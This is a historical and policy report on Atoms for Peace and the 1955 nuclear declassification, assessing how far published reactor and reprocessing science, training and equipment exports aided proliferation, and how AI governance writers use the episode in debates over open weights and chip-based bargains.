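# Atoms for Peace and the 1955 nuclear declassification as a precedent in debates over AI openness

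## What the United States released between 1953 and 1958, and what it kept secret

Atoms for Peace was a United States policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced it on 8 December 1953, and in August 1955 the United States and other countries published much formerly secret reactor science at a conference in Geneva. Some of the countries that benefited later built nuclear weapons. Writers on AI now cite the episode in arguments over open weights (the release of a trained AI model's numerical parameters for anyone to download, run and modify). If publishing a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and harmful uses) armed other countries in the 1950s, that seems to count against publishing powerful models today. But the United States also trained people and shipped materials and equipment in the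 same few years, and publication, training and shipments may not have mattered equally.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and reprocessing chemically separates it from the used fuel. A country with a reactor and a reprocessing plant can therefore get material for a bomb without enriching uranium, which is the main reason reactor science is dual-use. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to detect whether civilian material has been diverted to weapons. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to more countries, and people now also use the word for the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.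 Anyone with enough compute (chips and processing time) can run an open-weight model without permission.

### Secrecy, and the reasons for loosening it

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the American nuclear program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) calls such information "born classified", meaning that it was secret from the start until the Commission declassified it. The Commission could do this only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The Act also banned any exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses until Congress declared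 that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb.

Secrecy was incomplete, and the 1955 releases should be judged against what was already public. The government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and from 1947 the Commission offered radioisotopes to foreign researchers. Quist reports that, by the Department of Energy's later account, all the basic science was open by 1953. The remaining secrets were mostly about engineering, such as how to build a working reactor and how to produce fissile material in quantity.

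By then secrecy had failed to keep nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* stresses above all that Moscow would soon be able to offer other countries civilian nuclear help, and that American officials feared a Soviet propaganda victory in the developing world if Washington had nothing to offer. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, sees a further propaganda purpose in the peaceful atom, which drew attention away from Eisenhower's weapons buildup from 841 warheads in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. The Commission also wanted private companies to invest in nuclear power, which was hard while reactor technology was a military secret.

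Officials could support these releases without thinking reactor technology harmless. A 1946 State Department report had already described the peaceful and military development of atomic energy as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

### The speech and the program that followed

Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted to "hasten the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear". His proposal was narrower than the program that later took its name. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), the governments principally involved, including the Soviet one, would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it to peaceful uses, above all electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower thought the plan could start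 small and avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of a worldwide inspection system. He did not explicitly mention safeguards. Krige quotes aides who suggested setting the American contribution at a level the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match.

The speech was mainly about material. Declassification, training and reactor exports came afterwards, partly because officials saw that the agency would take years to set up. Through most of 1954 the Soviet government insisted on first discussing a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. That September, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the General Assembly that the United States would go ahead with willing partners, and he added an international scientific conference and a reactor school for foreign students to the plan. A conference of 82 nations adopted the agency's statute on 26 October 1956, and the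 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and apply safeguards.

The Atomic Energy Act of 30 August 1954 made it easier to release nuclear information. Congress left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, but the Commission could now declassify whatever it could publish "without undue risk" to defense and security. Congress also allowed exports of nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons.

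Training began within months at a new School of Nuclear Science and Engineering at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In the spring of 1955, according to TIME's *The Atom* (1955), 31 students from 19 nations were attending the school, and another 32 foreigners had signed up for a course on radioisotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By then, Japan, Italy and France had received technical libraries of nuclear information, each with 45,000 index cards.

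The United States supplied materials and equipment under bilateral agreements, the first of them with Turkey in June 1955. A typical agreement, Krige writes, gave the partner unclassified information on designing, building and running research reactors, and up to six kilograms at a time of uranium enriched to 20 percent, well short of weapons grade. By the end of 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) counted 41 agreements with 39 countries, 32 of them in effect. In February 1956 Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for reactors abroad. As conditions of supply, recipients would ordinarily return used fuel to American plants for reprocessing, keep accounts, admit inspectors and eventually accept IAEA safeguards. Published papers had no such conditions, and anyone could read them, including governments that had signed no agreement.

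### Geneva, August 1955

The International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy met from 8 to 20 August 1955. Krige counts more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries, almost as many observers, and over 900 journalists. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy program, presided. On the second day, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, handed Bhabha eight volumes of technical data. *Industrial Use of Atom* (1955), a report in The Press, called the volumes "complete technical blueprints" and described the delegates as "startled". The first volume gave details of six types of reactor then in use in the United States. The others covered reactor physics, nuclear design, power generation, materials, fuels, radiation shields and laboratory equipment. The newspaper's list does not include reprocessing or enrichment.

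The American delegation also contributed over 550 papers, which gave full engineering details of nuclear plants already running or under construction, as far as security limits still allowed. Other governments published too. The Soviet scientist D. I. Blokhintsev described his country's first atomic power station, which had started up in June 1954. Some physicists found the program a little dull. One Swiss participant wrote to a colleague that it was "nothing very interesting", a fair reaction if the basic science was already public and the new material was engineering.

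The Americans also flew in a small working research reactor, set it up in a wooden chalet on the conference grounds and let technically qualified visitors operate it. About 50,000 people saw it, and Switzerland bought it afterwards for $180,000. The day before Strauss presented the volumes, his delegation had announced the first price list for selling or leasing enriched uranium, ordinary uranium metal and heavy water (used in some reactors that run on natural uranium) to other countries.

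Accounts differ on how much the United States declassified in all. The Arms Control Association writes of hundreds of studies and reports. Krige writes that 25,000 reports had been reviewed by February 1956 and about a third of them released. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) reported in July of that year that it had reviewed more than 30,000 reports, declassified nearly 11,000, and moved more than 8,000 to a lower grade of secrecy. Quist gives the exact numbers as 30,773, 10,916 and 8,574. This report uses Quist's figures because they leave 19,857 documents under some classification, which is consistent with the Commission's later figure of "some 20,000".

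That figure comes from a review separate from the Geneva release, which thirty-five scientists and engineers carried out between April 1955 and February 1956. The Commission chose the reports for their possible value to American companies. For the conference, Quist gives another figure that is easy to confuse with this one, about 11,000 documents reviewed, but doesn't say how many were cleared. Much of what became available to foreign governments was released to help domestic industry, with no particular foreign reader in mind.

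### Plutonium chemistry and the French account

Reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, was the most sensitive subject published at Geneva. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist, later took credit for this. He had worked on plutonium in Chicago in 1942 and then led the Anglo-Canadian project's plutonium work in Montreal, and the Nuclear Museum notes that he is reputed to be the father of the French bomb. *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986), in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, gives his account. Under a secret agreement made at Quebec in 1943, the United States, Britain and Canada could not give nuclear information to outsiders without one another's consent, but France was not a party. By his account, the French government decided at his urging to publish its reprocessing method, and the Americans and British published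 too when they learned of the plan. He thought that if France had kept quiet, the subject would have stayed secret for a long time, with perhaps some effect on proliferation.

This is a man's account of his own influence, given 31 years after the event, and the documents support only part of it. The chemistry was certainly public by the autumn of 1955. Farley's *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), a State Department memorandum of 7 October, already describes the open literature as a sufficient guide to building a plutonium separation plant. The general American release in this field did come after Geneva. The Commission declassified almost all the basic chemistry and practical technology of processing spent fuel only in the revised guides of December 1956 and February 1957, and even then it withheld details for production and military reactors.

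The United States, Britain and Canada had agreed on a broad declassification at Harwell, England, in October 1954, and much of what the Americans presented at Geneva was released under that agreement. It is unclear how far the agreement covered reprocessing, so the French push may have mattered less than Goldschmidt remembered. His guess about lasting secrecy is harder to accept, because American companies wanted to build civilian reprocessing plants and the Commission revised its rules in 1956 largely to let them. France probably brought the publication forward by a year or two.

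### What stayed secret

Goldschmidt recalled that nearly everything was open at Geneva except bomb-making and enrichment. The Commission told Congress in 1956 that it was "tightly guarding" information related to military uses, and weapon design remained Restricted Data throughout the period.

The American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion to make uranium for both bombs and civilian reactor fuel. At a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission, probably in 1956, Commissioner Willard Libby advised against declassifying diffusion plant technology before "the forthcoming Conference". He is the only commissioner whose opinion the minutes record. He almost certainly meant the Eighth International Declassification Conference rather than the one in Geneva, because the commissioners approved delegates for the declassification conference at the same meeting. It was one of a series in which the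 United States, Britain and Canada aligned their secrecy rules. The technology stayed secret, and a classification review reaffirmed this in 1967. As late as 1989, only about half of the information on separating uranium isotopes was public.

The United States had kept uranium enrichment, one of the two routes to fissile material, secret but had released most of the information on the other, plutonium production. By early 1957, a foreign engineer could legally read published accounts of the reactors that make plutonium and the chemistry that separates it.

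Later releases made more material public but did not much change the boundary between what was open and what was secret. After the December 1956 revision, the Commission announced that "all the technology for industrial applications" was now in the open literature. In a second review, begun in February 1957, reviewers examined 18,677 secret documents and declassified 9,076. They went through about 10,000 more for a second Geneva conference in September 1958, and just before it the United States and Britain jointly declassified their research on controlled fusion. (Quist places both events in 1957, a year too early.) The Department of Energy later judged that everything on civilian nuclear power was public by 1959.

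### What officials expected

People in Washington and Moscow were raising the problem of proliferation before the 1955 Geneva conference. In a note he handed to Dulles in April 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pointed out that generating electricity from atomic energy also produces weapon material, so spreading civilian nuclear power would increase the world's supply. The Soviet government had its own reasons for obstructing the American plan, but it was right about the physics. The Americans answered that ways could be found to guard against diversion, and by November they were proposing that experts from the two countries study how. Goldschmidt said in 1986 that nobody was really worried about proliferation in the days of Geneva, which may describe the mood in Paris.

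Isidor Rabi was less confident. He was a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the Commission's General Advisory Committee and had been one of the main promoters of the Geneva conference. In September 1955, a month after it closed, he told Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on nuclear affairs, that without effective international controls even a country like India "would go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In the remark that survives, Rabi worried about plutonium production without effective controls and did not blame the published papers.

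Harold Knapp, an analyst on the Commission's staff, came closer to blaming them. He was in a group studying what controls should go with American fissile material sent abroad, and the October memorandum summarizes a first draft of his findings. He thought the main threat from Atoms for Peace came from power reactors and plutonium separation, more than from the material the United States itself might give away. He wrote that any reasonably industrialized country could now learn from the open literature how to build a plant that separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, for around $500,000. A natural-uranium reactor to produce that much plutonium would cost $10 million to $15 million. He concluded that a weapons capability in countries such as the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina was "not remote".

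Knapp's draft is the best evidence from the time that officials saw publication itself as a proliferation risk. But he did not estimate what the separation plant would have cost a country working without the literature, so his figures cannot show how much the release saved anyone. He also did not distinguish American papers from French or British ones. By his numbers, the reactor cost 20 to 30 times as much as the separation plant, which the literature explained. Even with the literature, a government still needed money for a reactor, uranium to run it and people to build it, unless another country supplied them.

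A country that already had plutonium would still need to design a bomb. Knapp planned to ask Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, how much work remained at that point and how far knowledge of advanced reactor design would help the country's scientists do it.

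## What recipient countries did with the knowledge and equipment

By Knapp's figures, the reactor was the expensive part of a plutonium program. Canada paid for most of India's. India ran it with American heavy water, separated the plutonium in a plant based on American designs, and exploded a device made from that plutonium in May 1974. Published information was only a small part of the help India received.

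### India

India's nuclear program began before Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Bhabha had founded a physics institute in 1945, and according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, France and India negotiated an agreement on reactor technology in 1951. But the program grew much faster after 1953, when Western suppliers began to compete for customers. An early result was Apsara, a small research reactor described in Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022). Britain supplied drawings, technical data and enriched fuel, and Indian engineers built the reactor themselves and started it in August 1956.

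CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, was the reactor that mattered for India's bomb. Canada agreed on 28 April 1956 to provide it as development aid. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarizes the terms: Canada paid the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing the reactor, while India provided the site, local labor and materials. Canada mainly supplied equipment. Sarkar traces the design to two French physicists who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal, so it probably owed little to American declassification.

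CIRUS ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium as a by-product. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but nobody outside India checked. The agreement did not provide for inspectors, and the IAEA did not yet exist when it was signed. A Canadian letter of February 1960, described in a document at the National Security Archive, extended the promise to any plutonium made from Canadian fuel. Under the letter, the Indian Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and carry out the inspections.

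The United States supplied the heavy water that CIRUS needed to run, but accounts differ on how much and when. Peter Lavoy's article for the Arms Control Association gives 10 tons in February 1955. Sarkar gives 10 tons in 1955 and 20 more in 1956, for a different Indian reactor. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, which are better evidence than either, show that the commissioners approved 11 short tons on top of 10 they had already authorized, for "an NRX-type reactor", the Canadian design used for CIRUS. *Recap of Meeting No. 1163* (McCool, 1956) dates that decision to 11 January 1956. The approved total was therefore 21 short tons, or about 19 metric tons. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) mentions a sale in 1960, which may be when the water was delivered, since CIRUS started up that year.

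India also promised to use the heavy water only in its research reactor program, for peaceful purposes, and not to pass it to another country. Bhabha objected to the safeguards in the standard American agreements, so the Commission's chairman, Strauss, had the material sold outside any such agreement. Strauss hoped the sale would lead to broader cooperation. Gilinsky's *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* argues that India later broke the contract, and that the State Department gave Congress misleading figures to hide the American role in the test.

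Training is harder to trace. The United States offered it to foreigners at Argonne, but Canada provided it for CIRUS, agreeing to train staff and send experts during construction and early operation. India also had scientists with foreign degrees before these programs began. Bhabha had a doctorate from Cambridge, and the physicist Basanti Dulal Nagchaudhuri had earned his at Berkeley under Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron. Sarkar puts more weight on what Indian engineers learned by building things in India, often from foreign drawings.

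American declassification mattered most for reprocessing. In 1959 Bhabha bought designs for a plutonium separation plant from Vitro International, an arm of an American company that had helped build such plants for the US weapons program. The designs used PUREX, the solvent process that the United States began using at its Hanford plutonium site in 1956. Bunn (2001), in *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs*, also attributes the Indian plant to PUREX technology declassified under Atoms for Peace. The sale was legal, and Sarkar writes that it was uncontroversial at the time. Indian engineers adapted the design and built the plant. No safeguards applied to it because it counted as Indian-built.

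India bought this information as engineering drawings, four years after the Geneva papers. If the open literature was as sufficient a guide as American officials thought in 1955, Bhabha had less reason to pay for drawings, though he may have wanted to save time. Declassification still helped him, because it allowed an experienced company to sell what it knew. Even with this help, the work was difficult. *Reprocessing Spent N-Fuel*, published on the anti-nuclear website DiaNuke, dates the plant to 1964 and describes a hasty design followed by contamination and breakdowns. In 1962 the government had allocated $2.5 million to the plant, five times Knapp's estimate for a small one.

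The United States did not help with the bomb itself. According to a memorandum Lavoy cites, Bhabha asked in January 1954 whether the Americans would share technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions, and they were "emphatically not interested". Ten years passed between the completion of the reprocessing plant and the test, and politics probably explains much of the delay. India had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Bhabha was by then publicly claiming that India could explode a device within 18 months of a decision, a claim Sarkar considers exaggerated. Nehru, the prime minister until 1964, remained formally opposed to nuclear weapons while his government kept the option open.

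Suppliers saw the danger before India's 1974 test. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Canadian officials were unsettled in 1968 by signs that India might be developing a nuclear device. In November 1970 the United States in effect warned India against using the CIRUS reactor for an explosive. India maintained that a "peaceful" explosion was allowed, and described its test of 18 May 1974 as one. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) still called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

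Most American aid to India had nothing to do with this bomb. Lavoy counts more than $93 million in loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, three-quarters of it for the power station at Tarapur. The heavy water would have cost about $1.2 million at the $28 a pound the Commission charged, so the dollar value of the aid is a poor guide to how much it contributed to the weapon.

### Israel, Pakistan and South Africa

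Lavoy writes that Israel and Pakistan, like India, diverted American nuclear assistance to military uses. Bunn's account of how the two countries got their fissile material does little to support this, unless Lavoy is counting trained people and general experience as assistance.

France supplied Israel's plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona without safeguards, supposedly for civilian use. Norway supplied heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, which Israel broke. Israel's main shortage was uranium, and in 1968 it apparently took 200 tons from a Belgian ship at sea. Bunn thinks an old allegation that Israel also stole highly enriched uranium from an American plant is probably wrong. The United States did support civilian nuclear training in Israel. An unplanned benefit was that Henry Gomberg, an American professor who was there in 1960 to work on the program, gave Washington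 information that helped it work out what Dimona was for, according to documents reproduced by Bunk, a history website.

American promotion probably did more to get Pakistan interested in nuclear technology, since Lavoy notes that it had no program before Atoms for Peace. But Pakistan made its first bombs from uranium, using secret centrifuge technology stolen from a contractor for Urenco, a European enrichment company. China also gave substantial help, possibly including a weapon design. Pakistan had earlier tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but American pressure ended the deal in 1977.

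South Africa's case is less clear. The United States sold it a research reactor, and Bunn thinks foreign help with its civilian program was important in building the technical base for its weapons program. South Africa then developed its own enrichment process, related to a German one, with substantial German help and some secret purchases. Training and experience may well have mattered, but the uranium in its bombs did not come from the American reactor.

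### Countries that stopped short

Taiwan, the closest comparison with India, received much the same equipment but depended on the United States for its security. Canada sold it a heavy-water reactor similar to CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water and a small amount of separated plutonium. A French company and a Norwegian expert provided reprocessing technology. Taiwan made some of the plutonium into metal, a form with little civilian use. Inspections in the 1970s suggested that it planned to divert more, and the United States forced it to dismantle its reprocessing facilities. Taiwan began building new ones in 1987 and stopped again under American pressure.

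The United States had similar influence over South Korea, which began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s. After Washington threatened to withdraw its support, South Korea gave up the program and in 1975 joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It also canceled an order for a French reprocessing plant. When it tried reprocessing again in the 1980s, American pressure stopped it.

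Argentina and Brazil both got American research reactors, and both later ran secret or unsafeguarded programs. Argentina built a reprocessing facility, reportedly with Italian and German help, and announced in 1983 that it had enriched uranium at a hidden plant. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret program alongside a large, safeguarded civilian one supplied by Germany. Staff trained in the civilian program moved into the secret one, which is the clearest example in Bunn's survey of civilian training being put to military use. Both countries abandoned their weapons efforts after civilian governments took over and relations between the two countries improved.

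In Sweden, American civilian aid may have reduced the risk of nuclear weapons development. The country had planned to get both electricity and bomb plutonium from heavy-water reactors. When the United States offered a different type of reactor, with fuel and safeguards, Swedish industry lost interest in the heavy-water design. The weapons program then lost its civilian justification, and by the mid-1960s the government had dropped it for lack of political support.

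### What publication did without supply

Most of these countries got equipment or direct help, so the effect of published information is hard to isolate. China is a better test because the United States had no civilian agreement with it in this period. Bunn finds that China adapted some minor uranium-processing procedures from technology the United States had declassified for civilian use. But its weapons came from a dedicated military program, with critical Soviet help.

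Iraq made more use of declassified technology. After Israel bombed its French-supplied reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. One method it used was the calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with magnets, which the United States had used and later declassified. Bunn thinks Iraq would soon have been able to build a weapon if the 1991 Gulf War had not interrupted its program. Iraq's use of calutrons is not direct evidence against releasing the Geneva papers, which covered reactors and reprocessing. But it shows that an abandoned method can still be useful to a government that has trouble buying a modern one. Iraq also acquired centrifuge technology covertly, so its enrichment program did not rely only on published information.

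NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) claims that France's release of plutonium chemistry at Geneva later assisted nine countries' weapons efforts, including those of Israel, Taiwan and Pakistan. But France supplied Israel with a whole reprocessing plant, Taiwan got direct foreign help, and Pakistan's first bombs used uranium rather than plutonium. The published chemistry may have helped their scientists understand what they were buying, but that would be a much smaller effect than the claim suggests.

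### Whether the policy accelerated proliferation

In *Atoms for Peace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2003), Leonard Weiss argued that the program accelerated proliferation, in the sense that it helped some countries achieve more advanced arsenals than they otherwise would have. That is easier to show than that those countries would never have built a bomb without the program. India's case supports his claim, because the heavy water and the reprocessing designs both went into the program that produced its bomb.

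Lavoy, replying in the same year, called this "correct but somewhat incomplete". He agreed that India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to build a bomb without the policy, but he also credited it with the IAEA, safeguards and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. He argued that these stopped more countries than the policy helped, and gave Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea as examples of countries that were stopped. Inspections did help in Taiwan. American pressure seems to have mattered most in South Korea, and a change of government seems to have mattered most in Argentina and Brazil. The four examples support a weaker claim, that safeguards and the norm gave governments something to enforce or join once they had other reasons to stop.

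Both men's arguments depend on what would have happened without Atoms for Peace. India already had an agreement with France, Canada and Britain were looking for reactor customers of their own, and the Soviet Union could soon have offered help too. But those suppliers might have been more careful if Washington had kept its restrictions. Governments might also have created safeguards anyway, perhaps after the first misuse of a civilian reactor, and if Lavoy assumes they would not have, he gives the policy too much credit.

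The number of nuclear powers suggests that capability often did not determine whether a country built nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine countries have the weapons, though about two dozen keep some ability to build them. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, argues that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building them. Security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions all affected that choice. Bunn likewise thinks security and domestic politics affect decisions about weapons more than access to technology does.

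But civilian aid can also change domestic politics. Bunn quotes the political scientist James Walsh, who suspected that the policy's biggest effect was "the spread of little Atomic Energy Commissions", many of which became advocates for the bomb. A new agency gives scientists a budget and access to political leaders. Bhabha had both, reporting directly to the prime minister. If Walsh is right, some governments may have wanted a bomb partly because of the help they received.

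### The limits of cross-country statistics

Political scientists have also compared many countries at once. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements. He states his conclusion in the subtitle of his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance: How "Atoms for Peace" Programs Cause Nuclear Insecurity*. Matthew Kroenig has studied sensitive nuclear assistance, the kind most directly useful for making weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014) looked at technical aid from the IAEA, and Miller (2017) asked why nuclear energy programs rarely lead to weapons.

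Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. If one in a thousand countries without civilian aid started a weapons program in a given year, and aid tripled that risk, the relative effect would be large, but 997 of every thousand countries with aid would still not start a program that year.

The harder problem is reverse causation. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, so aid and weapons programs would occur together even if the aid made no difference. Brazil sent an officer to Germany to look for centrifuges in 1953, before it had an American reactor. Yugoslavia used civilian research as cover for a weapons program. To correct for this, a researcher has to know what a government intended before it received aid, and governments hide such intentions. Suppliers also choose their partners. Aid will look safer than it is if they favor allies they can restrain,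 as the United States could restrain Taiwan, and more dangerous than it is if they favor countries that face serious military threats.

Counting American agreements also misses some of the help that mattered. India bought its American heavy water outside the standard bilateral agreements and the reprocessing designs from a company. These purchases contributed more to the 1974 test than the far more expensive Tarapur power station did.

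None of these measures captures the effect of the published papers. Researchers can compare countries that received a reactor with countries that did not, but the Geneva papers became available to everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Checking whether countries with more trained engineers moved faster after 1955 would not isolate the papers' effect, because those countries were also better able to use reactors, hire foreign experts and do their own research. Even with a reliable estimate of how civilian agreements affected proliferation, researchers therefore could not tell how much of the effect came from publication.

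## How writers on AI use the episode

Most writers on AI who invoke Atoms for Peace focus on the bargain it offered, civilian technology in return for promises and inspections, and say little about the papers released at Geneva. When writers do bring up the episode in arguments over open weights, they usually discuss the IAEA, the agency that grew out of Eisenhower's speech.

### What the literature takes from nuclear history

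*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, theory or institutions. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports on AI that used nuclear terms such as "atoms for peace". She added works from reference lists and excluded those that made no recommendations for AI or mentioned the analogy without studying a nuclear case. The review therefore includes little newspaper or magazine opinion.

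Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, including deterrence and control over key inputs such as chips. A third group discusses models for international institutions, most often the IAEA, and a fourth draws on nuclear power regulation for domestic safety rules.

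Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology made of software, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic problems and examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

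This is a good defense of studying the history, but not of using it to make predictions. The argument that publishing model weights will arm hostile governments, because publishing reactor science did, is a causal claim. It holds only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter and if publishing reactor science did arm hostile governments, which the record of the recipient countries leaves in doubt.

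Hardly any writers on AI use the episode in arguments about openness. Of the 43 works Hatz lists, she connects only two with Eisenhower's speech. Law and Ho (2023) discuss the IAEA's double task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*. The other, by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a bargain over AI chips. Explicit uses outside her list are similar. In 2023, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published a call for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) traces the IAEA to Eisenhower's speech and rejects the agency as a model.

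No author seems to have used the 1955 declassification to argue against open weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), on the legal limits to licensing models and classifying AI research, comes closest, but it treats the 1954 Act and later declassification as legal history. The clearest remark on released weights in Hatz's review comes from Sastry and colleagues, who compare controls on chips with controls on uranium but warn that they found no direct nuclear parallel to the risk of releasing a trained model's weights.

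### The bargain as a model

Patrick Roberts, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear issues at the State Department, wrote *AI for Peace* (2019) in response to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body. He proposed that the United States share peaceful uses of AI, for example in agriculture and medicine, with countries that accepted controls on military AI. The controls would begin as norms, such as human responsibility for lethal attacks, and inspections would follow.

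Roberts conceded that India and Pakistan had used Atoms for Peace technology in their weapons programs, though the evidence for Pakistan is weak. Like Lavoy, he thought the policy had still made the world safer, because it led to inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Roberts's plan gives countries a weak incentive to accept controls. He also wrote that AI code was too diffuse and widely available for governments to rely on rules against possessing or transferring it. But if a country can get the code without accepting controls, an offer to share it gives the country little reason to accept them. In 1955, by contrast, the United States was offering enriched uranium, which very few countries could make.

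O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, has a better answer to this problem, because advanced chips are scarce. His plan has three commitments:

- Member states would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes.
- They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little.
- They would keep nonmembers from undermining the first two commitments, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

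When O'Keefe wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce them. The United States and its allies could therefore shut out a country that refused to join or broke the rules. O'Keefe compared this leverage to control over highly enriched uranium. In an interview with Lawfare, he described the plan as an adaptation of the "atoms for peace style deal". Harvard JOLT, a law and technology journal, later published an endorsement of the plan.

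O'Keefe saw that a country might take the benefits and then leave, keeping whatever computing hardware and model weights it had received. India had done something similar with CIRUS and its heavy water. Several of the benefits he lists, such as subsidized access to models that run on someone else's computers, would be easier to withdraw than a reactor. Training given to people would be harder to take back, as Brazil's secret nuclear program showed.

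His plan would also limit open release. Models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement, so developers could publish them if national law allowed. For models known to pose a large risk, he suggests export controls could cover the weights themselves. Chips for Peace is stricter on this point than American policy was at Geneva.

O'Keefe lists several weaknesses in his plan. Chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement at a cost that governments would accept. The plan also works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, which is less likely if governments come to see AI as vital to national security.

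### Whether AI has a "weapons-grade" line

Hatz and a co-author examined proposals of this kind in a 2025 series, *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. Their main objection is that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. A nuclear supplier could offer uranium enriched to 20 percent and refuse to export anything above that. With AI, the same model may help one person design a medicine and another design a poison, so it is hard to say what a country would get and give up.

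They also point out that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe, so a country could not easily prove it was keeping its side of the bargain. Competition makes promises less believable too. The United States could be generous in the 1950s because it had a large lead in nuclear technology, while a company or country in a close race has strong reasons to put speed first. Restricting chips could make the race worse by deepening the divide between rival blocs.

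In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that governments negotiated the line, and that most proliferation crises involved disagreements over where it lay. India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion is one example. This history weakens the objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology, but doesn't remove it. Nuclear negotiators could at least measure enrichment and weigh plutonium, whereas AI negotiators would first have to agree on what to measure.

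Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the IAEA can do its job because experts know which nuclear activities could lead to a bomb and how to monitor them. When he wrote, there was no such consensus about AI, and many safety researchers were as worried about civilian systems as about military ones. Mauricio Baker, one of the writers in Hatz's review, is more hopeful about verification, arguing from the history of nuclear arms control that inspectors could manage it if they concentrated on hardware. That would help them check how much computing a country had used, but it would be less useful for finding out what a published model can do.

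Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" as one alternative to relying on hardware restrictions. Holden Karnofsky explains these in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what protections each would require. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must have safeguards against that use before releasing it. If the tests don't show such a capability, development continues.

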